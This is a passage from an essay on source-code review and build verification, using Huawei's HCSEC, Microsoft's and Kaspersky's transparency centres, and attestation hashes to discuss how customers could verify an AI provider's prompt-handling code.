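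Public audit depends much less on the provider's goodwill than private customer review does. Competitors can use the findings to improve their own services, and regulators can act on them. An outside researcher also has no contract to lose by publishing bad news.

### What Huawei's reviewers found

The UK has published an unusually detailed record of private source code review. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Oxfordshire in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the staff held the same security clearance as intelligence services staff. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its work programme. From 2014, a board with members from government, the network operators and Huawei oversaw the centre and reported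 publicly on it.

The reviewers had deeper access than volunteers usually get. In 2018, their centre of 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and weak cryptography. The NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference.

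Continuing access also let the reviewers check Huawei's repairs. In 2019 they found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and operators had to take extraordinary measures to reduce the risk. Huawei issued a patch on time, but the reviewers found that it included a new command that switched off other protections, as the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported.

#### Matching the source to the product

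HCSEC found it much harder to confirm that operators were running the code it had read. It first tried to match source to product in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source for the features British operators had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised to send the full code. The packages it re-sent the following year all contained more code than before, according to the 2018 report of the HCSEC Oversight Board.

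Access to the full source wasn't enough to verify Huawei's software, because the company compiled it on virtual machines that contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its outdated tools could produce different results from the same source. Components with identical version numbers differed significantly. HCSEC had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time.

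By early 2018, the two sides had made one of four pilot products build repeatably. British operators couldn't install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. In March 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that it could not be confident that the source code HCSEC had examined was "precisely that used to build the binaries running in the UK networks".

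HCSEC had verified a match for eight product builds by the time of the 2020 report. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei produced each match as a special project rather than through its routine build process. Huawei promised matches for all official releases of network products sold in the UK from December 2020.

Even these matches were looser than a published hash requires. HCSEC would accept a rebuilt program that was equivalent but not identical to Huawei's if Huawei could easily explain the differences. An AI company might find exact matching easier than Huawei did, since it runs its software on servers it controls and doesn't have to support years of equipment in other companies' networks. But it would be wise to design its build process for exact matching from the start.

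A match between source and binary also gives no assurance of good engineering or security, as the HCSEC Oversight Board stressed. It only confirms that reviewers are looking for flaws in the right program.

#### How independent the centre was

The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited HCSEC's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and generally found the controls effective. But the auditors found that in three cases in 2019, Huawei received a report before the NCSC or the operators did, though HCSEC had rated all the issues in those reports as low impact. HCSEC then changed its software to prevent this from happening again.

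HCSEC's director also needed a letter from Huawei granting authority over money and staff. The letter expired in December 2020 and Huawei was late in replacing it, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). A contractual matter that year also limited the NCSC's choice of which products HCSEC examined. The Oversight Board objected because the NCSC was supposed to have sole discretion. Ordinary customers should expect this problem too, since even a government can run into it.

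The reviews didn't settle whether Britain should use Huawei's equipment. The government tightened its policy in July 2020 after new American sanctions, which the NCSC feared would prevent it and HCSEC from giving sufficient assurance about some products. Parallel Parliament's *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025* (2025) records a minister telling Parliament in March 2025 that Britain was on a path to removing Huawei from its 5G networks completely by the end of 2027. The oversight board had told the public what the reviewers found, but by then the government had closed it and replaced it with arrangements inside a department, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

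### Microsoft's and Kaspersky's centres

Microsoft has offered governments controlled access to its source code since 2003. Participation is free, but Microsoft's *Program Overview* restricts it to national agencies that can sign an agreement for their government and protect confidential information. More than 100 agencies take part, representing over 40 countries and international organisations, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*.

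Agencies can read selected code for products such as Windows and Office on a secure website, but can't change it. They typically have to do this before visiting one of Microsoft's four review centres. Visits last from one day to two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Transparency Centers*. Visitors can bring their own tools if Microsoft approves them, and can compare individual programs with the ones Microsoft ships.

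In two weeks, or ten working days, five people who each read 500 lines an hour for six hours a day would read 150,000 of the tens of millions of lines an operating system can have. A short visit therefore suits a narrow question, such as how Windows generates random numbers, which is one of the uses Microsoft lists. Microsoft's descriptions of the scheme don't include findings, so an ordinary Windows user can't learn from them whether any agency has found a serious flaw.

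Kaspersky, a Russian maker of security software, also admits business customers to its 13 centres. Visitors can read the source code of every product that runs on customers' own machines, inspect all its updates, and rebuild the code to compare it with the public version. Before July 2023 they could read the source code of only the main products, according to Kaspersky's *Five years of transparency*. Kaspersky can refuse a request on security grounds. It describes academics and journalists only as possible future visitors.

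The company also refuses access to any intelligence or law enforcement agency with a mandate or capability for offensive cyber operations. This is sensible, because such an agency might prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it, and a private review benefits other customers only if the reviewer wants the flaw fixed.

Kaspersky (2026) reports 67 visits and seven completed product reviews since its transparency programme began, at a cost of more than $9.4 million. It gives no results from the seven reviews. Even so, the company offers more than most of its competitors. In a study of 14 security companies cited by Kaspersky, only three gave customers access to transparency centres.

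The United States still banned Kaspersky's security software in 2024. According to Vumetric's *Kaspersky says Uncle Sam snubbed proposal to open up its code* (2024), Kaspersky said it had offered the government outside review of its products, updates and detection rules, and that the government had snubbed the proposal. The US Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) doesn't discuss that offer by name, and the detailed reasons for rejecting the company's proposals are in a confidential appendix.

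The published reasons mostly concern what Kaspersky could do in the future. The department argued that the Russian government could force the company to help it, that managers could change internal data policies at will, and that the company could withhold updates from chosen customers. Reviewing the current source code doesn't remove any of those risks. A customer who reviews an AI provider's code faces a similar problem, since the provider can change the code after the review.

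### How a hash can spread the benefit

A published hash can turn one customer's private review into protection for others. Suppose a bank persuades an AI provider to show it the serving code:

1. The provider publishes the program's hash, which begins 4d90, in a public log with independent witnesses.
2. The bank's experts read the source, rebuild the program and get the same hash.
3. The bank signs a public statement that it has reviewed 4d90 and found nothing that stores prompts or sends them elsewhere.
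4. A hospital sets its software to accept only servers that attest to a hash with such a statement.
5. The hospital's software checks the server's attestation, finds 4d90 and sends a patient's notes.

The hospital has never seen the code or signed a confidentiality agreement. If the provider made a special version that copied the hospital's prompts, that version would have a different hash and the hospital's software would reject it. The hospital still has to trust the hardware and the bank's competence and honesty.

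The bank's review could help other customers even if the bank published nothing. If every customer's software accepts only 4d90, the provider can't show the bank a clean program and run another for everyone else. The bank's experts could see any code that copied prompts, which should discourage the provider from adding it. If the bank demanded a correction, every customer would get the corrected version.

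This fails if the bank finds a problem that the provider won't fix. The bank can switch providers, but if its contract forbids it to say why, the hospital will keep sending patients' notes to the same program. The contract would only need to let the bank publish a one-line approval of a hash and withdraw it later, without describing the code. The hospital's software could then stop accepting 4d90 without anyone revealing a secret filter.

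Someone also has to pay for the review. A $300,000 review that protects 1,000 customers equally costs $300 per customer, but each customer would prefer that another paid. A bank may also see little reason to pay for a review that protects its rivals. Customers could share the cost through an industry association, which would give small firms a reviewer they could not afford alone.

### How the protection fails

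#### Separate builds

One customer's private review protects another customer only if both use the same program. Huawei's customers often used different versions. In 2019, four British operators were running five versions of the same 5G base station, so HCSEC had to analyse different code for each operator. Huawei said the versions belonged to a single global product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board had no evidence of this and couldn't use reviews done in other countries.

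An AI provider might similarly have one build for its own website and others for several cloud platforms. Each would need its own review, although reviewers could save time by focusing on the differences. Even with a single build, reviewers would have to check which unmeasured settings the program accepts.

#### Silent updates

HCSEC aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. If an AI provider released new serving code every week and a customer reviewed it once a year, the customer would read one version in 52. The reviewer could instead read only the changes each week. That would be much less work, but the reviewer would have to stay under contract.

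The protection this gives depends on what customers' software does when a new hash appears. If it accepts every hash that the provider logs, the bank's approval of 4d90 no longer protects the hospital once the provider replaces that version. If it waits for a reviewer's approval, urgent repairs are delayed. As a compromise, the software could accept an emergency update for a few days, then reject it unless a reviewer has approved it. A dishonest provider could exploit those few days, though the log would preserve evidence of what it had run.

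#### Confidentiality terms

HCSEC's rules for reporting problems were much better than those of an ordinary confidentiality agreement. When it found a flaw, it normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, so Huawei couldn't hide it from its customers. The public got only an annual summary, without the details an attacker would need.

A contract that lets a reviewer report its findings only to the provider leaves other customers worse off. The provider might even mislead them by advertising that a well-known bank had reviewed its code, when the bank had found problems it wasn't allowed to mention.

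### Do many eyes find more flaws?

The public's chance of finding a flaw in published code depends on how many people read the part that contains it. Supporters of public code often argue that with enough readers, somebody will notice any flaw. Suppose a paid reviewer reads the relevant part and has a 50% chance of spotting a flaw there. Each member of the public who downloads the code has the same skill but only a 1% chance of reading that part, and so a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw. Twenty such people would find it about 9.5% of the time. Roughly 140 would match the paid reviewer, and 1,000 would find it more than 99% of the time.

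The calculation assumes that the readers' mistakes are independent. But readers who use the same method tend to miss the same things, which may be why all four volunteer reviews that Miller describes missed the flaw in Venice's encryption.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let c be the chance that a flaw is of a kind the shared method can't find, and q the chance that a reviewer misses a flaw of any other kind. The chance that all n reviewers miss it is

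c + (1 − c)q<sup>n</sup>.

If the reviewers' shared method never finds 40% of flaws (c), and each reviewer misses one in six of the rest (q), then each reviewer misses half of all flaws. Four reviewers together miss about 40%, compared with about 6% if they were independent. A hundred would also miss 40%, because adding reviewers doesn't help with flaws the method never finds.

Changing the method helps far more. If two of the four reviewers switch to an equally good method with unrelated blind spots, the chance that all four miss the flaw falls from 40% to about 17%. For example, one pair might follow a prompt through the system while the other attacks a running copy.

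These figures are only illustrations, since nobody can estimate c from one missed flaw at Venice. The same reasoning applies to private review. HCSEC's staff worked together and used the same tools, so they may have had the same blind spots. Reviewers who all rely on the same AI model to read code might also miss the same flaws. A provider that wants good coverage would do better to admit two teams with different methods than a dozen with the same checklist.

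### Between private and public

Providers can hire an outside firm to review their code and publish its findings, as Meta did with Trail of Bits, instead of showing the code to one customer or publishing all of it. This gives the public some of the benefit of a reviewer who has seen everything, but the provider usually chooses the firm and the scope. HCSEC's arrangement was stronger in one respect, because the government, not Huawei, was meant to decide which products the centre examined.

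Delayed disclosure is another compromise. A reviewer could tell the provider about a flaw immediately and publish it after a fixed period, such as 90 days, whether or not the provider had fixed it. The deadline gives the provider a reason to act and limits how long customers go uninformed. Sometimes, however, it is better to delay telling the provider. In 2019, HCSEC delayed giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant vulnerability so that the British side could assess it and reduce the risk first. A fixed deadline also suits ordinary bugs better than secret filters, because a description of how a filter works stays useful to attackers until the provider replaces the filter.

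A regulator's inspector could demand access that a customer can only request. The European Commission already has this power over general-purpose models, including access to source code. An inspector could examine the program behind a hash and publish an approval without publishing the code, so customers of every size could use the result. Kaspersky's rule about offensive agencies suggests that the inspector should be separate from any part of government that might want to exploit flaws in the program.

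A provider could also divide its code according to how much secrecy each part needs. The safety reason for secrecy is much weaker for the code that stores, deletes and forwards prompts than for a misuse filter. The provider could publish the data-handling code and show the filters only to a few auditors, with a separate hash for each part.

Kerner reports that Cohere plans to release Model Vault's full serving software as open source so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak customers' data. The approved measurements are already registered with Intel's attestation service. If the published source compiles to a program with those measurements, an outside researcher and a customer's private reviewer can both examine the version that customers' software accepts.
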